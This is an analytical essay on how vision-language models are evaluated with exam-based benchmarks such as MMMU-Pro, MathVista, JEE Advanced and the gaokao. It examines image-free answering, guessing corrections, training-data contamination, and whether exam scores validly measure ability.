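The first and last rows seem to conflict. Only 3% of the MMMU questions need no image, yet without the images GPT-4o kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Most of its correct answers in that test probably came from questions like the bacteriophage one, where a person would look at the figure but a model with broad knowledge can infer the answer, or from questions it had seen in training.

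### MMMU-Pro

MMMU-Pro is a revision of MMMU meant to remove questions that can be answered without their images. Yue and colleagues gave the MMMU questions, without images, to four open text-only models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B). Each model tried each question ten times and had to answer even if it responded that the image was needed. A model passed a question if it was right more than five times. The researchers dropped every question that at least three models passed, so a question could stay in even if two models got it right every time. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 in each of 30 subjects.

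They then raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra wrong answers, Claude 3.5 screened them, and human experts reviewed them twice. The experts also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.

In the last step, annotators displayed each question on a screen with varying backgrounds, fonts and sizes, and took a screenshot or photograph of it. This is the vision-only setting, a form of snapshot input. A model's overall MMMU-Pro score is the average of its ten-option and vision-only scores.

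The table follows GPT-4o through these steps. The last column applies the correction for guessing.

| | Chance (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 22.1 | 69.1 | 60.3 |
| After the filter, four options | 24.9 | 64.7 | 53.0 |
| Ten options | 12.8 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| Vision-only | 12.4 | 49.7 | 42.6 |

Adding options causes the largest drop in the raw scores, 10.7 points. Yue and colleagues take it as a sign that models can no longer rely on guessing and have to engage more deeply with the images. But if GPT-4o can solve 53.0% of the questions and guesses on the other 47.0%, and its guesses are right 12.8% of the time with ten options, it should score 53.0 + 47.0 × 0.128 = 59.0%. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore accounts for 5.7 of the 10.7 points, with no change in the model's abilities.

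The other 5.0 points need a different explanation. GPT-4o could probably rule out some of the original options without knowing the answer, and the added options gave it more plausible wrong answers to choose from. An added option might also be a defensible answer that the reviewers missed.

After the correction, the filter lowers GPT-4o's score by 7.3 points, more than the extra options (5.8) or the vision-only setting (4.6). The 7.3-point drop is approximate because the filtered set also has a different mix of subjects from the validation set.

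The vision-only setting makes the test harder, but it doesn't check whether a question needs its figure. A model could read the words in the photograph, ignore the cartoon and still answer "Western farmers". The setting mostly lowers the scores of models that read print badly. VILA-1.5-40B, an open model, scored 35.9% with typed text but 14.1% in this setting, barely above chance. Most models could transcribe the text accurately, and prompting them to do so before answering made little difference.

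### What a filter leaves behind

Removing the questions that models can answer without the image leaves those that need the image, but also those that are extremely hard or have a wrong answer key. No text-only model can reliably give an official answer that is false, so the share of faulty questions should rise as the filter removes sound ones.

*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MathVista, MMMU and MMMU-Pro, and had five models answer each item eight times without the image. The models scored 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of science diagrams. *MMGist* then removed the 40.7% of items that the models could usually answer without the image, followed by those that nearly all models could answer with it.

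The filters left 8,831 items, of which human experts confirmed 1,569 (18%) as faulty because the key was wrong, the question was ambiguous or the scoring program could not recognize a correct answer. If none of the discarded items were faulty, about 7% of the original pool was, so the filters could have made faulty items up to 2.6 times as common.

There are good replies to this objection. MMMU-Pro was filtered with text-only models, so the filter did not select for questions that defeat vision-language models. GPT-4o solved 64.7% of the remaining questions with four options, so most of them are neither broken nor impossibly hard. Human review also catches many faults. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models, and reviewers found faults in 27.8% of the 695 items that no model solved, so most of the unsolved items were hard but sound. Filtering also barely changed the order of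 the models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the rankings before and after, although the average score fell by 20 points.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, for which the researchers reviewed every item by hand to make sure it depended on its image. The best of the 16 models they tested averaged under 60%. Huang and colleagues object that a model can still choose the right option on such an item without understanding it.

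Another approach is to repair weak questions. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, wrote 2,366 questions about pictures from Polish life and tested drafts on models that received either no image or no question. If models still did well, they replaced wrong options with more plausible ones, made the question open-ended, reworded it or dropped it. Repairing questions keeps more of the good material than filtering does, but it can't be used when an exam's original wording must be preserved.

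### Extra questions and redrawn figures

Huang and colleagues added two questions to each original one, one about what the picture shows and one about the knowledge needed, making 2,138 sets of three. Their main measure, Genuine Accuracy, counts a set as correct only if all three answers are right. On this measure, GPT-4o averaged 30.06% with images and 8.07% without, while graduate students averaged 62.89%. On the original questions alone, GPT-4o averaged 64.71% with images and 52.97% without, so the stricter measure widens the gap from about 12 points to about 22.

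Huang and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's low score as inconsistency, meaning that it often gets the main question right without the understanding that question should require. But any model's score falls when it has to get three answers right. On the MathVista questions, GPT-4o got 55.16% of the main questions, 57.32% of the perception questions and 54.25% of the knowledge questions right. If its results on the three were independent, it would get all three right 17.2% of the time (0.5516 × 0.5732 × 0.5425), compared with the actual 15.43%.

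The lack of connection is strange, since the added questions are supposed to be steps towards the main answer. Either GPT-4o reached its answers in some other way, or the added questions are not steps. In one geometry example, GPT-4o gave the correct relation between two angles and then miscounted the triangles in the figure. A student could miscount the triangles and still understand the angles.

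*MathSight* has three versions of the figure for each of its 661 mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 45.39% with the original figures, 41.50% with the hand-drawn copies and 40.85% with the photographs, and most other models varied by a few points. GPT-5 answered 34.19% of the problems correctly in all three versions and 48.11% incorrectly in all three. The researchers conclude that the models hardly use the figures. However, a model that read every version perfectly would also give the same answer each time, so stable scores can't establish whether a model reads the figures or ignores them.

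Judging whether these questions need their images requires the run without images, and its results are odd. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, scored 40.85% with the original figures and 50.53% with none. The tiny Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 33.74% to 61.72%. It is hard to believe that a model this small can solve over 60% of a mostly graduate-level set without the figures, far more than GPT-5. A scoring error, or a difference in the prompts or problems used for that run, seems more likely. The researchers also claim that images contribute less as problems get harder, but 603 of their 661 problems are at graduate level, which leaves few easier ones for comparison.

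### Image use in recent models

By 2025, models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the images, despite the filter meant to remove such questions. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from all 1,730 questions, GPT-5.1 answered 829 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 and Gemini 3 Pro 772, or between 45% and 50%. Random guessing would score about 25% with four options per question, as they describe the benchmark, or about 13% on the standard version, which has up to ten. The models scored far above both. Newer models have broader knowledge than the four models used for filtering, and may also have seen some of the questions in training.

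Asadi and colleagues then deleted every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³), so luck could explain much of the 75% that were deleted.

On the remaining questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% with the images, Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.2% and GPT-5.1 67.1%. All three had failed every one of these questions without the images, so the images must have given them a lot of information. But after the same procedure on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with up to five options per question, all three scored between 15% and 23%, roughly what they would get by guessing.

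Asadi and colleagues instead emphasize that models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images are removed. That ratio isn't adjusted for guessing. A model that scored 75% with images and 25%, the level of pure chance, without them would still keep a third of its accuracy.

Open questions written to require looking at an image are much harder to answer without it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, on 522 tasks about images and other media with the media removed. The model passed 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once, mostly by guessing on questions with two possible answers. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without the image on another set built for this purpose.

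Writing new questions doesn't guarantee that they need their images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which is not based on exams, models answered 49% to 60% of 960 items correctly without the image and 57% to 94% with it.

### Whether exam questions do better

Several recent studies report that models do worse on exam questions with figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) found that every model did much worse on them, especially Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of questions with figures was 2.6 times as high in the electrical engineering exams as in the computer engineering exams. On text-only questions, the performance gap between the two subjects almost disappeared.

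On the licensing exam for US nuclear reactor operators, one fine-tuned model that could look up reference text scored 82.53% on text-only questions and 68.38% on the 136 questions with images. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) points out that the two sets contain different questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the images. The questions with images could be harder for other reasons.

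Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *JMed48k* by testing models on the same 2,579 image questions with and without the images. The questions come from the official licensing exams for 11 Japanese health professions. Each question is grouped by whether the model answered it correctly both times, only with the image, only without it, or neither time. This separates gains from losses, which can cancel out in the overall score.

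For the six commercial models, removing the images lowered scores by 5.7 points on the physicians' exam and 39.8 points on the public health nurses' exam. The nurses' figure is imprecise, since the published percentages fit a set of only 36 questions, but the gap is still large. A plausible reason is that a physician's question usually describes the patient in words, and a good description often points to the diagnosis without the scan. If a public health question asks about a chart or table, the numbers may appear nowhere else. The specialized medical models did poorly in a different way, since they still gave many of their correct answers without the images.

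The MIR, Spain's exam for specialist medical training, is an extreme case. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested two open models on its 171 image questions with the real image, with no image, and with an image from another question.

| | Real image | No image | Another question's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 67.8% | 69.6% | 67.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 62.6% | 64.9% | 63.2% |

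The real image changed between 13% and 20% of the answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Gemma answered 58% of the questions correctly under all three conditions, and MedGemma answered 56%. Neither model is among the strongest, and a better one might benefit more from the images. The 95% intervals are also consistent with a benefit of up to about 3 points.

By these checks, exam questions as a group don't need their images more than questions from other sources do. Removing the images lowered GPT-4o's score by 9 points on the MMMU questions and 10 on the MathVista questions. On real exams, the drop was zero on the MIR, about 6 points on the multiple-choice questions of Japan's school assessment, and 40 on the public health nurses' exam. The purpose of the picture seems to matter more than whether the question came from an exam.

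Examiners also have little reason to make an image essential. Sighted candidates have the picture in front of them, so repeating its content in the text does no harm and may help a nervous candidate. In the Japanese air pressure question, for example, a speech balloon repeats both readings.

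## Published papers, memorised answers and rising scores

A model can also answer a question without its image if its training data included the question and the answer. Exam questions are especially prone to this contamination because exam boards publish old papers and other people publish the solutions.

*mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) tested vision-language models on 1,460 questions from the 2019 to 2025 sittings of JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The official archive has the papers but not all the answer keys, so the researchers also collected answers from five coaching companies, which publish detailed solutions every year. All the sources agreed on 90.8% of the questions, so the key is probably sound. But because the coaching companies publish their solutions, a typical question is online in several places with a worked solution, and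 can easily end up in a model's training data.

School exams are no better protected. *MDK12-Bench* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) started from 5.8 million exam questions in open-access online repositories, which any model developer could also download.

*PersianMedQA* (2025) uses official Iranian medical residency exams and counts their PDF format as some protection against models having seen the questions in training. The paper also reports a web search for fewer than 50 of the questions, which found almost no exact matches. This is weak evidence, since software can extract text from a PDF and a web search covers only part of what a training set may contain.

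Memorising test questions can greatly raise a model's score. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) describes an experiment in which small Llama 2 models were deliberately trained on reworded test questions from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scores rose from 28.7 to as high as 95.3. The effect should be much smaller in ordinary training, where exam pages are a tiny part of the data.

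### How researchers look for contamination

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they test for contamination indirectly. One method is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it can produce the rest. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave three leading models the first 35% of each question and its image. A second run added the exam's name and year to the prompt. Both runs left out short questions, which often begin with stock instructions. The tests found no strong evidence of memorisation, and adding the name and year didn't clearly improve the models' results.

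Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this kind of test goes wrong. Seven open models were each given the opening of 500 mathematics problems, and a problem was flagged as memorised if the model's continuation closely matched the real ending. Most of the flags were for problems with short endings, such as "Find m+n", which are easy to complete without having seen the problem. When Qwen2.5-7B received 60% of the text, the test flagged 31.5% of the problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with 25 or more.

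Anand also ran the test on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest newer than all seven models, so none of them could have seen the problems. When the models were given 80% of the text, 6.2% of their continuations still matched the real ending exactly. There were no such false alarms when they were given 60% or less.

The test may also miss real contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of the same 500 problems exactly from the first 60% of each. A model that DeepSeek trained from it could reproduce only 2.6%. The newer model may have kept the benefit of seeing the problems but lost the ability to recite them, although Anand does not claim to have proved this. By the same reasoning, KMMMU's negative result is only weak evidence that the models had not seen the questions.

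*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* uses another method. A language model wrote altered versions of each exam question, and the tested models had to pick out the original. The results suggest negligible contamination. However, the standard prompt for this quiz names the dataset, and the name of a new dataset gives a model little information. The quiz also detects only memorisation of the exact wording. A model that learned the question from a translation or paraphrase might fail to pick out the original but still answer correctly.

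Researchers designed most of these detectors for text. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) argues that such detectors often overlook the images, and instead tests models on altered versions of image questions.

*PISA-Bench* tests for contamination by running models without the images, on the assumption that a model that can answer without the picture has probably seen the question before. Accuracy fell substantially, and the paper concludes that the benchmark was not contaminated. I would put little weight on this test, because a model can answer from clues in the text without having seen the question. A model that has memorised a question together with its picture may need the picture to recall the answer, so a fall in accuracy doesn't rule out contamination.

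### Compiled and generated items

A benchmark compiled from existing datasets can contain questions whose answers are already public. The answers to MathVista's main test set are withheld, though those to its *testmini* subset are public. Withholding them keeps the benchmark's own answer file out of training data, but most of the items came from datasets that were already public, such as ScienceQA, which includes explanations of its answers.

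Images also recur across datasets. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared the images in three general benchmarks, none of them based on exams, with three public training sets. In the worst case, 84.46% of a benchmark's images were in the training set, and for 33.13% the training caption also revealed the answer.

Generated items are safer because a builder can replace them if they leak, but a developer can still train a model on the same type of puzzle.

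### New sittings as fresh tests

Exam boards publish their papers, but they also write new ones every year. A model can't have memorised a paper that was written after its training data was collected. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj call testing models on these newer papers "dynamic prevention", in contrast to checking for leaks afterwards.

New sittings also provide a test for contamination, because a model that does much better on old papers than on new ones may have memorised the old ones. Some years are harder than others, so *MathArena* (2025) adjusted for difficulty using human results from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It treated scores from the two years as equal if they matched the same human percentile. Many models did 10% to 20% better on the 2024 contest than their 2025 scores predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40% better.

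The JEE results are harder to interpret. Mukherjee and Ghosh treated the 190 items from 2025 as a fresh test. GPT-5 scored 79.5% on them, and its overall score implies about 84.6% on the earlier years. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 81.8% to 77.4% on the 2025 items, while Qwen3-VL-235B rose slightly, from 44.4% to 46.2%.

A fall of five points could come from contamination, a harder paper or chance. The benchmark counts each question once in English and once in Hindi, so the 190 items are about 95 different questions. For a model that scores 80%, the typical chance error on 95 questions is about four points. Reliably detecting a five-point fall would take roughly 500 questions from each period, far more than one sitting provides. JEE Advanced has released only total scores, so researchers can't use students' results to adjust for each question's difficulty.

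Scores on the Polish medical exams show no clear drop. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), several models scored about as well on the 2025 papers as on those from 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 scores were not an outlier. *PersianMedQA* also reports steady results on the newest papers, but with a dip in 2020 and 2021 that the researchers attribute to harder papers during the pandemic. They may be right, but that explanation would fit almost any dip, and checking it would require the candidates' own results.

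A new exam paper can also contain old material. According to Anand, MathArena found similar versions of several 2025 AIME problems that were online before the contest. New papers also become old ones for later models, and the 2025 JEE could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

### MDK12-Bench

MDK12-Bench has far more questions than a single exam sitting, and researchers can use its labels to test the effects of difficulty, exam year and changes in presentation. Zhou and colleagues started with 5.8 million questions and cut them to 4.2 million with automatic rules, to 0.6 million with GPT-4o and to 0.2 million with a review by schoolteachers. They then translated the questions from Chinese into English with GPT-4o and removed more faulty ones, which left 141,320.

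The questions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, geography and information science. The five formats are single choice, multiple choice with several correct options, fill-in-the-blank, true or false, and open-ended. Each question has a difficulty label and an exam year from 2016 to 2025. (The paper gives the span as 12 years, but it is ten.) Only 63,463 of the questions, or 44.9%, come with images. Most experiments use a subset of 14,856 questions, split equally among easy, medium and hard.

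On MDK12-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored highest at 67.8%, followed by the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 67.5%. Both models are now outdated. In the first version of the paper, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported 59.4% and 51.9% for them. The subset changed slightly between versions, and the marking may have changed too, so an MDK12-Bench score is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

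On average, accuracy was 8.3 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones. But the labels don't predict difficulty in every subject. GPT-4o did slightly better on hard biology questions (69.2%) than on easy ones (67.2%). When Zhou and colleagues gave two models the facts relevant to each question, accuracy rose by about 7 points on easy questions and 2 on hard ones, which suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem on the hard ones.

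Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy was lower on the newest exams than on the oldest, by 12.3 points on easy questions, 13.4 on medium and 11.6 on hard. They suggest that newer exams contain concepts and wording that the models had seen less often in training. Contamination of the training data with the older exams would produce the same pattern.

The paper's year-by-year scores for five models don't fit either explanation well. The table shows the average of the five, in per cent.

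| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63.3 | 60.9 | 51.1 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Hard | 54.9 | 41.8 | 52.4 |

On the hard questions, the gap between 2016 and 2025 is only 2.5 points. All five models did better on the hard questions of 2025 than on those of 2024, but worse on the easy ones. If memorisation were the main cause, scores on the newest hard questions should not rise for every model. More likely, scores vary because the questions collected for each year differ in difficulty.

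### Rewriting the questions during the test

Zhou and colleagues also changed the questions during the evaluation, which they call dynamic evaluation. They altered the text of 2,637 questions with images by replacing words with synonyms, paraphrasing sentences, and converting questions to another format, such as from multiple choice to fill-in-the-blank. They altered the images by adding a border, by inverting the colours and adding speckled noise, and by slightly changing the style with an image-generating model. A GPT model checked each result and discarded any whose meaning had changed.

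| | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 58.1 | 41.6 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.4 | 47.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 40.9 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 41.7 | 26.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.3 | 26.1 | 1.2 |

The paper gives the average drop as 13.7 points, but these six drops average 11.4. In a separate experiment on InternVL2.5-8B, combining all three text changes lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, and combining all three image changes lowered it by 12.7.

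Zhou and colleagues interpret the drops as poor generalisation, possibly because the models had overfitted to their training data. But some of the changes would lower scores even if no model had seen the questions. A model that can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest would score 55% with the options (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25) and 40% without them. Inverted colours and noise also make a figure harder to read.

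A fairer test would apply the same changes to questions that the models can't have seen. If accuracy fell by 11 points on old papers and by 8 on new ones, only the 3-point difference would suggest memorisation. The year labels in MDK12-Bench allow this comparison, at least for models whose training ended before the newest papers were published.

Rewriting also makes it unclear whether a question is still a real exam item, and once an AI model has redrawn the picture, it is a generated one. A rewritten question loses much of what makes exam items valuable. No student has answered it, so there are no human results to compare with. A paraphrase may lose the examiner's careful wording, and converting a question to fill-in-the-blank removes the trap options. Changes can also introduce errors. For example, inverting the colours turns red litmus paper cyan, which would ruin a chemistry question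 about acids unless the automatic check caught it.

However, a paraphrase or a border leaves the subject matter and the required reasoning unchanged, and a student who understands the question should be able to answer either version. The MDK12-Bench originals are translations, so they already differ from the printed papers. It is most sensible to report the score on rewritten items beside the original score, as Zhou and colleagues do. Only the original score can be compared with students' scores, and only if the students sat the same questions.

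### How far scores have risen

Scores on the best-known benchmarks have risen quickly. Mukherjee and Ghosh compiled the later scores for MathVista and MMMU-Pro from public leaderboards in 2025.

| | Early result | Later top score |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 49.9% (GPT-4V, 2023) | 84.9% (Qwen3-VL-235B, 2025) |
| MMMU-Pro | 51.9% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 78.4% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| *EXAMS-V* and its successor at ImageCLEF | 42.8% (GPT-4V, 2023) | 84.1% (winning team, 2026) |

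The *EXAMS-V* row compares different questions, so it is only a rough guide. Some exam benchmarks were nearly saturated when they appeared. The best score on the Korean medical questions, for example, was already 96.9% in February 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken the models in the table and would probably score higher.

A benchmark can saturate well below 100%, because some items have wrong keys or ambiguous wording. It can also stop separating the best models before it saturates. Qwen3-VL-235B leads Gemini 2.5 Pro on MathVista by 84.9% to 84.6%, a difference of three questions if both scores come from the 1,000 *testmini* items. On the JEE questions, the same two models scored 44.6% and 81.2%, a gap that doesn't show in their MathVista scores. Part of that gap comes from the exam's difficulty, and part may come from the Hindi half, since open models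 generally did worse in Hindi.

Contamination probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Scores in the table rose by 27 to 41 points, while the strongest models' scores fell by about five points on the 2025 JEE paper. These figures come from different tests, so researchers can't subtract one from the other. But GPT-5 got almost 80% on a paper that was new at the time, a score earlier models could not plausibly have reached by memorisation.

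### Humanity's First Exam

High scores on hard exams don't guarantee that a model is reliable on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers wrote the questions rather than taking them from an exam, and 316 have images. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

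The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each model tried every question six times, without tools. The table shows the five best models. The last column is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| | Correct on one attempt (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
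| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |

The average in the last column is 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable with so many attempts. If Gemini 4 Neon's errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 59% of the time (0.968¹⁶). Its actual result is much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

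Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model attributed 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped little with these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

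The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the questions weren't chosen to be hard for them in particular. Most of the image questions use pictures generated by Gemini. The human comparison is also limited, because nobody measured how consistently people would do over 16 attempts. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, below the top models' scores.

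*HumanSightBench* (2026) supports the main finding with 2,876 short-answer questions about visual perception. The questions are easy for people, but the models tested showed consistent weaknesses on them.

These results matter for exam scores in two ways. First, an average of 90% can describe a model that always fails the same tenth of the questions or one that fails a different tenth each time. The difference matters little in a comparison with students, who sit an exam once, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the model every day, and only repeated attempts can reveal it. Second, giving credit for any success in several attempts hides unreliability. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on the JEE questions, but Mukherjee and Ghosh report 100% when it had three attempts. Their percentages for repeated attempts are all multiples of 1/34, so they probably come from a sample of only 34 questions.

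A model's score on a hard exam is a poor guide to its performance on easy tasks. A person who passes a physics exam can almost certainly count the mugs in a picture, so examiners have no reason to test it. The order of difficulty is different for models. Kelly and colleagues found that the categories hardest for people, such as logical deduction, tended to be the easiest for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). Counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest categories for people, were among the hardest for models.

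## What the claim of realism establishes

Builders of exam benchmarks often cite the origin of their questions as a reason to trust the scores. Takami and colleagues call authentic school exams a "high-validity test bed" for vision-language models. *EuraGovExam* says its questions test models under conditions that "closely approximate real examination settings". Yue and colleagues describe MMMU-Pro as "closely mimicking real-world scenarios".

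These claims describe different kinds of realism, and a benchmark can have any one of them without the others. Takami and colleagues mean that the question is authentic, because a ministry wrote it and pupils answered it in an exam. The *EuraGovExam* claim is about the conditions of the test, and the MMMU-Pro claim is that people bring such tasks to an AI model.

The Japanese questions are authentic, but the models received them as typed text with separate figures. *EuraGovExam* shows each question as it appeared on the page and, like a real exam, bans search engines and translators. But a candidate works through a whole paper under a time limit and marks an answer sheet, while the model gets one cropped question at a time and scores zero if its last line departs from the required wording. The researchers also hope that the benchmark will support e-government and the analysis of public documents,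 but that work doesn't involve choosing from options A to E.

Yue and colleagues call MMMU-Pro realistic because users often send a screenshot of a question instead of typing it out. But annotators, not users, made the benchmark's pictures by staging them on a screen.

### From a score to an ability

Nobody can observe an ability such as scientific reasoning directly, so testers call it a construct and look for tasks that reveal it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, using a team of 29 experts. They split the idea into several parts:

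- Face validity means that the test looks like a sensible test of the ability.
- Content validity means that it covers all the important aspects of the ability.
- Ecological validity means that it is relevant to real settings, and predictive validity that its scores forecast later performance.
- Convergent and discriminant validity mean that its scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and only with those.

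Exam questions have face validity almost automatically, because they already serve as a test for people. The other parts of validity need evidence, and some of the evidence on convergent validity is discouraging. Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are level on MathVista but 37 points apart on the JEE questions, although both benchmarks test problem solving with pictures.

Evidence of construct validity is often missing. Bean and colleagues found some in 53.4% of the papers they reviewed, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers classed exam-style science questions as "representative" tasks, which appeared in 36.9% of the benchmarks. These percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

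On its own, an exam score is a count of right answers. Turning it into a claim about what a model can do takes four premises:

1. The exam measures an ability in people.
2. The model faces the same task that people faced.
3. A right answer from the model rests on the same ability.
4. The score predicts how the model will perform outside exams.

### Does the exam measure an ability in people?

This premise has the most support. Test developers commonly pilot draft questions on people to find the bad ones and measure how hard the rest are. For Japan's assessment, the official report also states what each question is meant to test and sorts pupils' answers into types, so outsiders can check whether the wrong answers reflect the intended difficulty.

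Exams still test only part of an ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that suit arithmetic by hand. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers. Takami and colleagues acknowledge that using a single year's exam limits what their benchmark covers, because some question formats appear only in certain years.

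The marking scheme can be selective too. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), an article on high-stakes English tests, points out that if a scheme leaves out part of the ability being tested, human and AI markers will both reproduce the gap. Close agreement between them is therefore necessary but not sufficient for valid marks.

No test covers everything, but an exam at least has a published syllabus against which to judge its coverage. That advantage applies to the exam as a whole. A builder who keeps the multiple-choice parts of the New York physics paper and drops the written ones cannot use the evidence for the full mark to support scores on the remaining questions.

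### Does the model face the same task?

Changing how people take a test can change what it measures. *When the Target Domain Changes* recounts how the developers of TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, had to show that moving it to the internet did not add difficulties unrelated to English. Giving an exam to a model as image files, instead of to a person at a desk, is a much bigger change, and exam benchmarks rarely include similar evidence.

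One trial came unusually close to a complete exam. In June 2026, the education research institute of the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), a Guangdong newspaper, gave eight models the gaokao, and the results appeared in *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026). The institute used the best web version of each model with reasoning at the highest setting. Every model got the same prompt and one attempt, and nobody edited the answers. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and worked solutions under the official marking rules, without knowing which model had written each answer.

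Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 tied for first on the science track (Chinese, mathematics, English, physics, chemistry and biology) with 708 points out of 750. In Guangdong, that would put them among the top candidates whose scores the province keeps hidden. On the history track, only Spark X2 passed 700.

Essay scores ran from 53 to 57 out of 60. Qwen 3.7 Max, which had the best essay, lost one point for its length (1,228 characters) and two for a weak ending and an ordinary theme. Spark X2 lost 2 of 17 points on the final mathematics problem for using a symbol from university mathematics. Other models reached correct answers by methods outside the syllabus, which puts marks for working at risk. Such deductions in mathematics are reasonable for a pupil who has to show command of the school course, but they are weak evidence of a model's mathematical ability.

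The institute did not have official copies of every paper, so it reconstructed the questions by cross-checking several copies circulating online. The newspaper warns that they may not match the originals exactly. The institute also could not get the complete Guangdong geography paper and used one from Shandong province instead. This substitution affects the history-track totals but not the 708, because the science combination does not include geography.

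A more serious gap is that the newspaper does not report how the models received the figures. If staff uploaded pictures, the science scores partly reflect an ability to read diagrams, but if they typed descriptions, they had already read the diagrams for the models. The newspaper also doesn't mention whether web search was off, which matters because the questions, perhaps with solutions, were already online. The trial is good evidence that models can write answers that experienced teachers mark highly under rules made for pupils, but not that models can understand an exam paper's images.

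A benchmark need not reproduce exam conditions in every detail. A difference matters if it changes the score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as the Cyrillic questions in *EXAMS-V* and the strict reply formats in other benchmarks probably did.

### Does a right answer rest on the same ability?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that it was dead. They also point out that test developers calibrate a test on a particular population. The SAT, an American university entrance test, suits older adolescents, and young children's scores on it would not mean much.

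The condition they want researchers to check is called measurement invariance. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the ability, X the answers to the test, and g a group of test-takers. A test is invariant for that group if

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In words, once you know someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to should tell you nothing more about how they will answer.

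To test this, researchers often use a simple model of the mark on each question i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

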